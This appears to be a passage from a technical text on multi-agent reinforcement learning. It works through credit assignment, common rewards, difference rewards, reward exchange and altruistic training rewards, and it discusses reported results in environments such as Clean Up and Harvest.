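Even if the best outcome is the only equilibrium, an agent has to find out how its own actions affect the total. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose 101 players each start with 1 unit and may pay it to give the others 3 in total, or 0.03 each. Each gift adds 2 to the group's total, as in the two-player game. If everyone gives half the time at random, the rewards that a player learns from look like this:

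| Training reward | Effect of the player's own gift | Standard deviation caused by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Own task reward | −1 | 0.15 |
| Group's total | +2 | 10 |

A player rewarded with the group's total learns the right behavior, but more slowly than it would learn the wrong behavior from its own reward. To measure the effect of its gift on the total with a standard error of 1, a player has to compare about 200 rounds in which it gave with 200 in which it did not. With a single partner, two rounds of each are enough. Using the average instead of the total does not help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

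The noise persists as long as the agents keep exploring. Matignon and colleagues point out that if $n$ agents each explore with probability $\epsilon$, the probability that at least one of them explores is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With ten agents and an exploration rate of 5%, at least one agent explores in about 40% of steps.

A common reward can also reinforce doing nothing. Suppose one of the 101 players keeps its unit in a round when 60 of the others give. The total is 221, above the average of 202, so a policy-gradient algorithm that compares rewards with their average makes keeping more likely, even though the total would have been 223 if the player had given. Such mistaken updates occur in about 46% of the rounds in which the player keeps its unit. Correct updates outweigh them in the long run, since keeping lowers the total by 2 on average, but training may end before then. *A Review of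 Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* uses the term "lazy agent problem" for cases where some agents become complacent because the others' work already brings in the shared reward.

### Individual and common rewards in nine environments

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared individual rewards, a common reward and partial reward exchange in nine environments, using two to seven agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In a reward exchange, each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and passes the rest to the others. The exchange ratio is the weight of another agent's reward relative to the agent's own, so it is 0 for individual rewards and 1 for a common reward.

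Besides Clean Up, the Coin Game and three Harvest maps, the environments include four less familiar ones. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or mine gold together for 8 each. In Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward only the agents that did not eat them. In Gift Refinement, a token triples when an agent gives it away. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, which determine their payoffs when they meet.

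The table shows the mean returns. The last column gives the smallest ratio that achieved at least 95% of the highest return.

| Environment | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common | Smallest sufficient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
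| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

A common reward beat individual rewards in every environment, and in Harvest: Open it raised the return more than sixfold. But in four environments, a ratio of 0.5 did even better. The difference was small in three of them, but in Clean Up the return was 970 with the common reward and 1,780 with the 0.5 ratio. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. Both groups cleaned about the same number of river tiles, 110 with the common reward and 107 with the best exchange, so the common-reward agents probably fell behind in picking apples. That fits the explanation, because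 a common reward doesn't separate the apples an agent picks from those the others pick, which makes it harder for the agent to learn from its own picking.

Under the 95% rule, Harvest: Open needed a common reward, while a ratio of 0.75 was enough on the other two Harvest maps. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the walls on those two maps, which divide the orchard into rooms and make restraint easier. But at 0.75, Harvest: Open missed the threshold by only 6 points, less than the variation between runs. The results at 0.25 are better evidence that the open map is harder, because returns hardly rose above the selfish level on Harvest: Open but roughly doubled or more on the maps with rooms.

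In Gift Refinement, even a ratio of 0.75 reduced the return by about a third. Guo and colleagues suspect an unusually strong incentive to free-ride. But the giver loses 1 token and the recipient gains 3, so giving should benefit the giver at any ratio above 1/3. The lower return may be due more to the difficulty of discovering the benefits of giving than to an incentive to keep tokens.

### Difference rewards

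The group's total is a noisy training reward because most of it has nothing to do with the agent that receives it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, subtract that part. An agent's difference reward is the group's total $G$ minus what the total would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action $c_i$ while everyone else acted as they did:

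$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

If the default action in the gift game is to defect, player 1's reward for cooperating is 6 − 4 = 2 when player 2 cooperates and 4 − 2 = 2 when player 2 defects. Its reward for defecting is always 0. With 101 players, a gift still earns its giver exactly 2, because the other players' gifts appear in both totals and cancel out. The standard deviation of 10 disappears, so a player can find the better action by trying each one once.

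Wolpert and colleagues tested the method on a problem where 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. If $x$ agents come on a given night, that night adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the group's total, which is highest when six agents come. There are too many agents for this to happen every night. In one experiment, each agent received an equal share of the value added by its night. These agents prefer the emptiest night, so in equilibrium 24 come each night and the weekly total is about 3.1. The optimum is about 13.2, with six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

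Difference rewards can break up an even spread of agents across nights. When 24 agents come every night, an agent lowers the total by about 0.058 if it stays on its night but by only 0.052 if it moves to another, so it does better by moving and making the other night more crowded. In 50 runs, agents with difference rewards converged to optimal performance. Agents trained on the group's total did worse, and those with equal shares did worst. Each agent needed to know only how many others had come on the same night.

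This method does not solve the climbing game. The subtracted term depends only on what the other agents do, so best replies and equilibria stay the same as with the common reward. With C as the default, player 1's average rewards against a random partner become −8 for A, −7.33 for B and 0 for C, so C still looks best.

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for the group's total and a record of what every agent did. The designer then replaces one agent's actions in the record and leaves the others' unchanged, even if the other agents would have acted differently without that agent. Wolpert and colleagues' guarantee that an agent's difference reward rises and falls with the group's total holds only if the agent's actions don't affect what other agents later do.

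Clean Up violates this condition. If the total is the number of apples eaten, erasing one agent from the record removes only the apples it ate. The apples that others could eat because it cleaned the river remain, so its difference reward equals its selfish task reward. To credit the cleaning, the designer would have to rerun the environment without that agent and predict how the others would respond. Wolpert and colleagues also propose giving one joint difference reward to agents that strongly affect each other. In Clean Up, nearly all agents do, which brings back the common reward.

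A learned estimate can replace the formula. The *Review* describes COMA, a policy-gradient method that trains a network to predict the group's return for every combination of actions. To score an agent's action, COMA takes the prediction for that action and subtracts the average prediction over all the actions the agent could have taken. If both players of the gift game cooperate half the time, cooperating scores +1 and defecting −1. Since the predictions include future rewards, COMA can credit cleaning for apples that others eat later. But the network has to learn these predictions from the same noisy totals, and the number of action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

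Value decomposition networks (VDN) avoid this growth by treating the group's value as the sum of one estimate per agent. This assumption fails in the climbing game, where the value of A depends on the partner's action. If the training data come from random play, the best-fitting sum ranks each player's actions by the averages in the earlier table, so both players choose C. Guo and colleagues found that VDN beat individual rewards in Coins, the Harvest maps, Mushrooms and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, but did less well in the harder dilemmas.

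Difference rewards are also unsuitable as actual payments. In Garrido-Merchán's example, three agents together produce 14 units, partly through bonuses for teamwork. Their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 because more than one agent gets credit for the same bonus. This does no harm in training, but a firm that paid its suppliers this way would owe them more than they had produced. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all orders in which the team could have formed, divides the 14 units exactly. But calculating it requires the value of every possible subgroup, and the number of subgroups doubles with each additional agent.

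### Agents with different owners

Wolpert and colleagues assume a designer who controls the entire "psychology" of every agent. Competing companies have no such designer. Suppose the players in the gift game have different owners, and each owner decides whether to train its agent on the group's total or on its own reward. The owners care only about their own agent's task reward:

| | Owner 2: group's total | Owner 2: own reward |
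|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1: group's total** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Owner 1: own reward** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original gift game, so the owners face the same dilemma as their agents would. Consistent with this, Piche and colleagues' language models trained on the summed reward earned less against a selfish partner than selfish models did.

More training would not make a common-reward agent harder to exploit. In the gift game, giving to a partner who always defects still raises the total by 2, so an agent that perfectly maximises the total keeps giving and ends up with 0. In longer games, the agent would withhold a gift only if that led its partner to act in ways that were better for the group later. It has little opportunity to learn when withholding has this effect if all its training partners cooperate.

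Guo and colleagues observed such exploitation when they mixed agents trained on a common reward with selfish agents trained on their own rewards. In Harvest: Open, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns by eating the last apple in each patch. The cooperative agents had learned to leave more apples on the trees and tended to harvest less when a selfish agent was present. In Harvest: Closed, more than one selfish agent was needed to do comparable damage, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find the way into the other.

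Agents that were not trained together can fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each send one of two symbols, and both score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may produce a pair that always sends the first symbol, and another a pair that always sends the second. Both pairs are optimal, but an agent from one run scores 0 with an agent from the other.

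Owners do sometimes have a reason to agree on a common reward, but this can harm others. If the two sellers in the earlier pricing example trained their programs on their joint profit, each program would learn to charge the monopoly price, at the customers' expense.

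## How much should an agent care about the others' rewards?

A common reward gives every other agent's reward the same weight as the agent's own. The gift game needs much less. Suppose player 1's training reward is its own task reward plus $w$ times player 2's:

$$R_1 + wR_2 = (1 - p + 3q) + w(1 - q + 3p)$$

The slope in player 1's cooperation probability $p$ is $3w - 1$. If $w$ is above 1/3, this is positive for any $q$, so cooperation is dominant. The threshold is the same as for selfish learners in the repeated game, who gained by cooperating if their partner's reciprocity was above 1/3. In both cases, a player gives up 1 to give the other 3, and gains only if more than 1 comes back.

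In a reward exchange, two players each keep a share $s$ of their own rewards and give the rest to the other. If a gift takes 1 from the giver's reward and adds 3 to the recipient's, the giver loses $s$ and gets back $3(1-s)$ after the exchange, so cooperation is dominant if $s$ is below 3/4.

### Two measures of the threshold

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add $\alpha$ times the sum of all payoffs to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some welfare optimum is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. In the gift game, mutual cooperation gives each player $3 + 6\alpha$, and a player who defects alone gets $4 + 4\alpha$. These are equal at $\alpha = 1/2$, so the selfishness level is 1/2. At this level, each player weights its own reward by 1.5 and its partner's by 0.5, so the partner's reward again has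 a relative weight of 1/3.

A player who leaves mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the group's total reward by 2, and the selfishness level is the ratio of these numbers, 1/2. In general, it is the largest such ratio among all profitable moves by one player away from the optimum. If there are several optima, the one that gives the lowest level counts. Adding 10 to every reward changes neither the gain nor the loss, so the selfishness level stays the same, unlike the price of anarchy. If only player 2's rewards are multiplied by 10, the optimum becomes the outcome in which player 2 exploits player 1, and the level falls to 1/29.

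In the stag hunt, the selfishness level is 0, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. The measure therefore does not indicate whether learners will reach that equilibrium.

The self-interest level is a stricter standard. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define it as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, while cooperation is dominant for every agent. It is 3/4 in the gift game. In a social dilemma with $n$ agents where every switch to cooperation raises the total reward, it is at least $1/n$, the share at which all agents receive a common reward.

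The share of its own reward that an agent can keep falls as the group grows, even if the dilemma seems no harsher. In the five-player game where a gift of 1 brings the other four 0.75 each, an agent still has to weigh every other player's reward 1/3 as much as its own. But each player now divides the reward it gives away among four others, so it can keep at most 3/7 of its reward, or about 43%. With 101 players and gifts worth 0.03 to each of the others, it can keep only about 3%.

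Much of this sharing may be unnecessary. Suppose the five players sit in a circle and each can give 3 units to the player on its left. If each player shares only with the player on its right, who gives to it, each can again keep 3/4 of its reward. Willis and colleagues also define a general self-interest level for such targeted exchanges. They find that, with the right structure, cooperation does not always become harder as players are added.

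Apt and Schäfer found infinite selfishness levels for standard models of overused commons and of competing firms. The earlier pricing example shows how this can happen. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 8 and one lowers its price by $d$, its own profit rises by $6d - 2d^2$ while their joint profit falls by only $2d^2$. The seller gains twice what the pair loses with a cut of 1, and 29 times as much with a cut of 0.1. A small enough cut therefore remains tempting unless the sellers weight both profits equally.

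An infinite level does not mean that a moderate weight achieves nothing. If each seller counts the other's profit half as much as its own, both charge 6.80 and earn about 69 together, compared with 64 for selfish sellers and a maximum of 72. (Their customers would prefer them to care less.)

### Finding the threshold by training

Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated the threshold by training agents in three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. These environments have many steps, so the threshold can't be read off a payoff table. The agents first learned from their own rewards alone, while the researchers added players one at a time. The researchers then gradually lowered the share of its reward that each agent kept, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage and five random seeds. Their estimate is the largest share at which the total reward was not significantly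 lower than the best they measured.

Training deliberately started from selfish policies. If agents cooperate after that, the exchange has pulled them out of a bad equilibrium, which suggests that few or no bad equilibria remain.

In Commons Harvest, selfish agents managed the orchard well in groups of up to four, but performance collapsed with five or more. The table shows the total rewards of seven agents near the threshold:

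| Share kept | Weight of each other agent's reward | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2/5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 3/5 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. These levels are far below the gift game's 3/4, mostly because the number of agents differs. The corresponding weights on another agent's reward are between 1/3 and 1/2, not much above the gift game's 1/3. The weight for Clean Up roughly agrees with earlier exchange experiments by Guo and colleagues, where a weight of 0.5 worked best.

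The evidence that Clean Up requires more sharing than Commons Harvest is thin. Willis and colleagues rejected a share of 0.29 in Clean Up because the total reward was lower than the best total (p = 0.06) and their threshold was 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, both environments would have had the same estimate. The result also depends on what agents have learned beforehand. Agents that had first learned to play alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though more slowly.

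In recordings from Clean Up made before the reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared and returned only when no more grew. After the exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so all its reward came from its share of the others' rewards.

The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms give 1 to the agent that eats them, while green ones give 2, divided equally among all five agents. A selfish agent has reason to eat green mushrooms even though it gets only 0.4 from each, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent benefits when others later eat the extra green ones. Agents that trained with all five players from the start did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that started in smaller groups, where each gets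 a larger share of a green mushroom, learned to eat more green ones. Reward exchange did not benefit these agents further. Low welfare among selfish agents can therefore result from a failure of learning, which may also be why Guo and colleagues saw gains from exchange in a similar mushroom environment.

### One caring agent in a stag hunt

In the stag hunt, concern for the partner changes which equilibrium the learners reach. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, joining the stag hunt changes a player's own expected reward by $4q - 3$ and raises its partner's by $4q$. A player that gives its partner's reward a weight of $w$ therefore prefers stag if

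$$q > \frac{3}{4(1+w)}$$

Setting $w$ to 0 gives the earlier threshold of 3/4 for individual rewards, and setting it to 1 gives the earlier threshold of 3/8 for a common reward. Caring about the partner's reward helps because a hunter who chooses hare may leave its partner alone with the stag.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, analysed players who start with a belief about their partner, choose their best reply and adjust the belief to what they see. If both beliefs start above the players' thresholds, both hunt stag and grow more confident. If both start below, the same happens with hare. If all starting beliefs are equally likely, the chances in our stag hunt are:

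| Players | Certain to settle on stag | Certain to settle on hare | Depends on who adjusts faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One weights both rewards equally | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both weight both rewards equally | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one player care about the other's reward halves the chance that failure is certain, even if the other player stays selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in every two-player game of this kind, the good outcome becomes easier to reach when either player cares more about the other's reward. They also trained pairs of policy-gradient learners in a stag hunt, varying the loss from hunting alone, and found that one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

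The caring agent itself earns more when the pair settles on hunting stag, so an owner who wants only a high task reward for their own agent may have a reason to train it on both agents' rewards. The owner has no such reason in the gift game, because a selfish partner would exploit the agent, as Peysakhovich and Lerer warn. They also note that a selfish agent does better than a caring one if its partner adapts too little to learn to hunt stag.

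Results were mixed in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance of the good outcome. When all five were connected to each other, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In another game, each of five players chose an effort level, and the lowest effort determined everyone's benefit. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. If everyone else makes a low effort, an agent that works harder lowers its own reward and helps nobody, so caring about the others' rewards gives it no reason to work harder.

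In grid worlds with two agents, how much a single prosocial agent helped also depended on the details of the environment. In one, agents could pick young plants for a reward of 1 or wait for them to mature and bring both agents 2. A single prosocial agent helped here because once it learned to wait, its partner could easily learn to wait too. In another, a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt any agent that met it alone. The chased agent usually met the stag before its partner arrived, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away. Making both agents prosocial worked better, since each then had a reason to spare the other from harm.

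### Preferences modelled on people

A fixed weight on others' rewards is a simple form of altruism. People also care about how rewards are divided. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed that people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, earning more. Hughes and colleagues turned this into a training reward for sequential social dilemmas in 2018. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give its formula for $N$ agents:

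$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's task reward at the current step, and $e_i$ is a running sum of its recent rewards. Agents compare running sums because they rarely receive rewards at the same moment. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having a lower sum than another agent, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for having a higher one.

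If we apply the formula to the total rewards in the gift game, a player who exploits a cooperator gets $4 - 4\beta$ instead of 4, so cooperating with a cooperator is better if $\beta$ is above 1/4. But cooperating with a defector gives $-4\alpha$, while defecting gives 1. With $\beta$ above 1/4, inequity aversion therefore removes greed and increases fear, which turns the gift game into a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and mutual defection remains one.

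The two weights can have other effects in longer games. Agents that dislike being ahead have a reason to share the cleaning in Clean Up, while those that dislike being behind have a reason to fire at agents who take too much in Commons Harvest. This can deter overharvesting, but agents can also fire too much. When Mohamed and colleagues tested the method with seven agents in Commons Harvest, where each hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward, the agents finished with an average total reward of −1,935.

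Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism with fairness in one formula. It applies to the returns that agents expect from now on, so an agent that is cleaning does not appear worse off merely because its apples have yet to grow:

$$\left(a R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-a) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

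The parameter $a$ is the weight on the agent's own return. If $\rho$ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. Lower values of $\rho$ put more emphasis on the smaller return. For Clean Up, Wei and colleagues chose $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. In the gift game, an agent with these settings would value mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 1, exploiting its partner at 0.01 and being exploited at 0.67. It would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. With the same $a$ but $\rho = 1$, it would value being exploited at 2.8 and would always cooperate. Fairness can thus protect an altruist from exploitation, but it also brings back the risk that both agents defect.

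Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Clean Up ten times with each training reward. In a hard version, the cleaning beam failed half the time:

| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Apples per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Group's average | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

When each agent was rewarded with the group's average, one agent always cleaned and the other picked the apples. They cleaned almost as often as the agents with altruism and fairness but collected far fewer apples. When Wei and colleagues varied the parameters, more altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while more fairness divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly. Their combined reward also did best in Harvest, but they compared the methods there with only one random seed.

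### Do mixed populations do better?

Social psychologists use an angle called social value orientation to describe how people weigh their own outcomes against others'. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents a target angle and penalised them for missing it. The angle is 0° if an agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others get any. Because the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, an agent with a target of 45° avoids the penalty even when everyone gets equally little, which may help explain why such agents earned almost nothing in Clean Up.

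The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played in randomly drawn groups of five. In some populations, all agents had the same target. In others, the targets varied around a mean. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same:

| Targets | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
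| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When all agents were trained to maximise only the others' rewards, a few still specialised in eating the apples and collected most of the reward. In Clean Up, the mixed populations with a mean angle of 75° collected more than three times as much reward as these fully altruistic populations and divided it much more evenly.

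McKee and colleagues take this as evidence for diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°. The only direct comparison between mixed and uniform populations with the same mean is at 45°, where the mixed populations collected slightly more reward than the uniform ones in both games but divided it less evenly. Among the mixed populations, a higher mean went with higher median returns in both games. More variation helped slightly in Harvest when the mean was high, but the same effect was not significant in Clean Up. The results are therefore good evidence that the average degree of concern matters and weaker evidence that agents should differ in it.

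### Caring without seeing the others' rewards

All these methods give each agent access to the others' rewards, which separate companies may not want to share. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees the others do. An agent that has been rewarded for eating apples can infer that an apple is good for another agent too.

In Clean Up with five agents, the agents collected the most apples, about 1,530, when they were trained to raise the others' average reward and were given the others' true rewards. But they split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest agent earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates of the others' rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

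These agents also beat inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much as the other group's. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the true rewards were misleading, because an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning. But their method also estimated each agent's expected future rewards, so the comparison does not show that agents do better without access to the true rewards.

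When agents could see only the area around them, their estimates of future earnings became unreliable. The inequity-averse agents reacted to gaps in earnings that did not exist, and their cooperation collapsed. Another version, which favoured actions that were followed by good results for others, kept working. In Commons Harvest, using true rewards led to larger harvests, but nearly all of the extra apples went to one agent.

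The method still requires a lot of information. During training, every agent receives the others' observations and actions. Its estimates of their rewards are most accurate when all agents value the same things. In a test where two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did, agents using estimated rewards still divided the returns more evenly than agents using the true ones.

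### When caring makes the worst case worse

In the gift game, more concern for the partner never lowers the total reward, but in some other games it can. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* examines players who give the others' costs a weight between 0 (ignoring them) and 1 (counting them as much as their own). The table shows, for weights of 0 and 1, how far the total cost in an equilibrium can exceed the minimum.

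| Game | Worst equilibrium, selfish | Worst equilibrium, equal weights | Limit for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion with linear costs | 2.5 times | 3 times | falls from 2 to 1 |
| Cost sharing among $n$ players | $n$ times | no limit | falls from $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$ to 1 |

Suppose ten players each use one of two facilities, and the users of a facility split its cost equally. One facility costs 18 and the other costs 1. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 1.80. A selfish player would switch to the cheap one, pay 1 and save 0.80. The others would then pay 2 each and soon follow, until all ten shared the cheap facility for 0.10 each.

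Now suppose that every player counts the others' costs half as much as its own. A player who switches alone still saves 0.80, but the other nine together pay 1.80 more. Half of that is 0.90, more than the player saves, so nobody switches. The group keeps paying 18 for something it could have for 1, because each player gives weight to the extra cost its switch would impose on those who stay.

In the earlier example of three drivers, concern for others can also stabilise the bad equilibrium, in which everyone takes the long route. A selfish driver loses nothing by switching to the short route. But the switch makes the other two drivers lose 1 minute in total, so a driver who cares about them even slightly will stay on the long route.

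In both examples, the first step towards the optimum harms the group, and only later steps make up for it. Caring agents weigh this harm, so they may not take a step that selfish agents would. Social dilemmas as Willis and colleagues define them do not have this problem, because each switch to cooperation raises the total by itself. Before making agents more altruistic, a designer can therefore check whether the group gains when one agent alone moves towards the desired outcome.

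The stag hunt fails this check, since a lone stag hunter lowers the total from 6 to 3. Concern for the partner still helps, because it lets players reach the good equilibrium from more starting points. The price of anarchy does not reflect this improvement, because the worst equilibrium is still two hare hunters, even with equal weights. A higher price of anarchy for a class of games also does not mean that typical games in the class get worse. For example, when drivers each choose one road from the same set, and delays grow linearly with traffic, the bound on the price of anarchy for equilibria without randomising falls from 4/3 to 1 as the drivers become more altruistic.

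### Altruists among egoists

When there are very many drivers and each has a negligible effect on traffic, full altruism always leads to the lowest total travel time. But Brown (2020) proved in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that a mixture of altruists and egoists can do worse than egoists alone.

An example with three roads, adapted from Brown's proof, shows how. Road A always takes 19 minutes and road C always takes 10. The travel time on road B is 20 minutes multiplied by the share of all drivers who use it. Half of the drivers can use only A or B, and the other half can use any road. If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take B and the rest can take C, so everyone's trip takes 10 minutes.

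Suppose the restricted drivers are now altruistic. Each one on road B travels for 10 minutes and delays the others there by a combined 10 minutes. Road A takes 19 minutes, but using it delays nobody, so the altruists move to A. Selfish drivers then switch from C to B until B takes 10 minutes again. The selfish drivers are no better off than before, while the altruists now need 19 minutes, so the average rises from 10 to 14.5 minutes.

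When an altruist compares its options, it assumes that the other drivers will stay on their current roads. If they did, moving to A would save the group 1 minute. But selfish drivers fill the space the altruist leaves, which cancels the benefit.

Brown proved that mixing altruistic and selfish traffic can raise total travel time by up to 50% in road networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, if travel times rise linearly with traffic. Selfishness alone can raise it by at most a third above the optimum. The possible harm from mixing is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1, and grows if travel times rise more steeply. Mixing does no such harm in networks of parallel roads that are all open to everyone, or in the gift game, where each additional altruist raises the total reward by 2 whatever the others do, although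 the altruist still loses reward.

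## Can taxes, payments or contracts repair the incentives?

A designer can attach rewards and penalties to what agents do instead of making them care about each other. Some added rewards cannot change the incentives because they cancel out over time.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add small bonuses to speed up learning, for example when a robot gets closer to its goal. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

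$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives the potential of the state it enters and gives back the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The last step holds because final states have a potential of zero. The starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) concluded in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that no agent's best reply changes, and therefore that the Nash equilibria stay the same.

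Suppose a designer tries to reward giving in the gift game by adding a state that a player enters after making a gift, with a potential of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player gets a bonus of 1.8 for entering this state. Leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 2, which is discounted to 1.8 at the time of the gift. The bonus and penalty cancel, so defecting is still dominant.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proves that any bonus that depends only on the old and new states but lacks this form changes the equilibria of at least one game. Such bonuses can therefore remove a dilemma or create one.

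Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that a Q-learner with shaping behaves exactly like one without it whose initial estimates in each state are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Suppose two players in the repeated gift game share a Q-table, never explore, and defect if two estimates are tied. If all their estimates start at 0, they defect forever, because defecting brings a positive reward. Now let $\Phi$ be 4 after mutual defection and 5 after mutual cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.6, defecting turns out to be worth less than 4, so the players try cooperating, and within a few rounds they cooperate for good.

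A poorly chosen potential can also lead learners to a worse equilibrium. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) therefore proposes that the designer adjust the potential until the agents reach the equilibrium with the highest welfare.

*ARMS* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for deterministic environments. The equilibria stay the same under any new reward that preserves each agent's ranking of the possible sequences of events. This guarantee cannot hold for players who randomise. If the reward for hunting stag together rises from 4 to 100, each hunter still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the probability of the partner hunting stag above which it is better to hunt stag too falls from 75% to 3%. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, but learners are much less likely to reach it.

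### Charging for the harm

To remove a dilemma, the added reward has to depend on what an agent does to others. A Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges each agent for the harm its action does to others or pays it for the benefit. In the gift game, a gift benefits the partner by 3. The table shows player 1's training reward if the designer pays 3 for each gift or charges 3 for each failure to give:

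| Player 1's training reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive: cooperate / defect | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Payment of 3: cooperate / defect | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| Tax of 3: cooperate / defect | 3 / 1 | 0 / −2 |

Either way, cooperating is now better by 2, the amount a gift adds to the group's total. A difference reward creates the same incentive.

Any payment above 1 would also make cooperation dominant, but a designer who pays the full 3 doesn't need to know what giving costs. With a payment of 3, a player gives exactly when the gift is worth more than it costs. Other payments can fail when the cost changes. If the cost rose to 2, a payment of 1.5 would no longer be enough. If it rose to 5, a payment of 6 would make players give even though each gift destroyed 2 units.

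In a longer game, somebody has to work out the external effect of each action. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, let a central tax planner learn this. The planner observes the full state and all agents' actions. At every step, it sets a tax rate $\theta_i$ on each agent's reward and a share $\delta_i$ of the revenue that the agent gets back. Agent $i$ then trains on

$$r_i - \theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j$$

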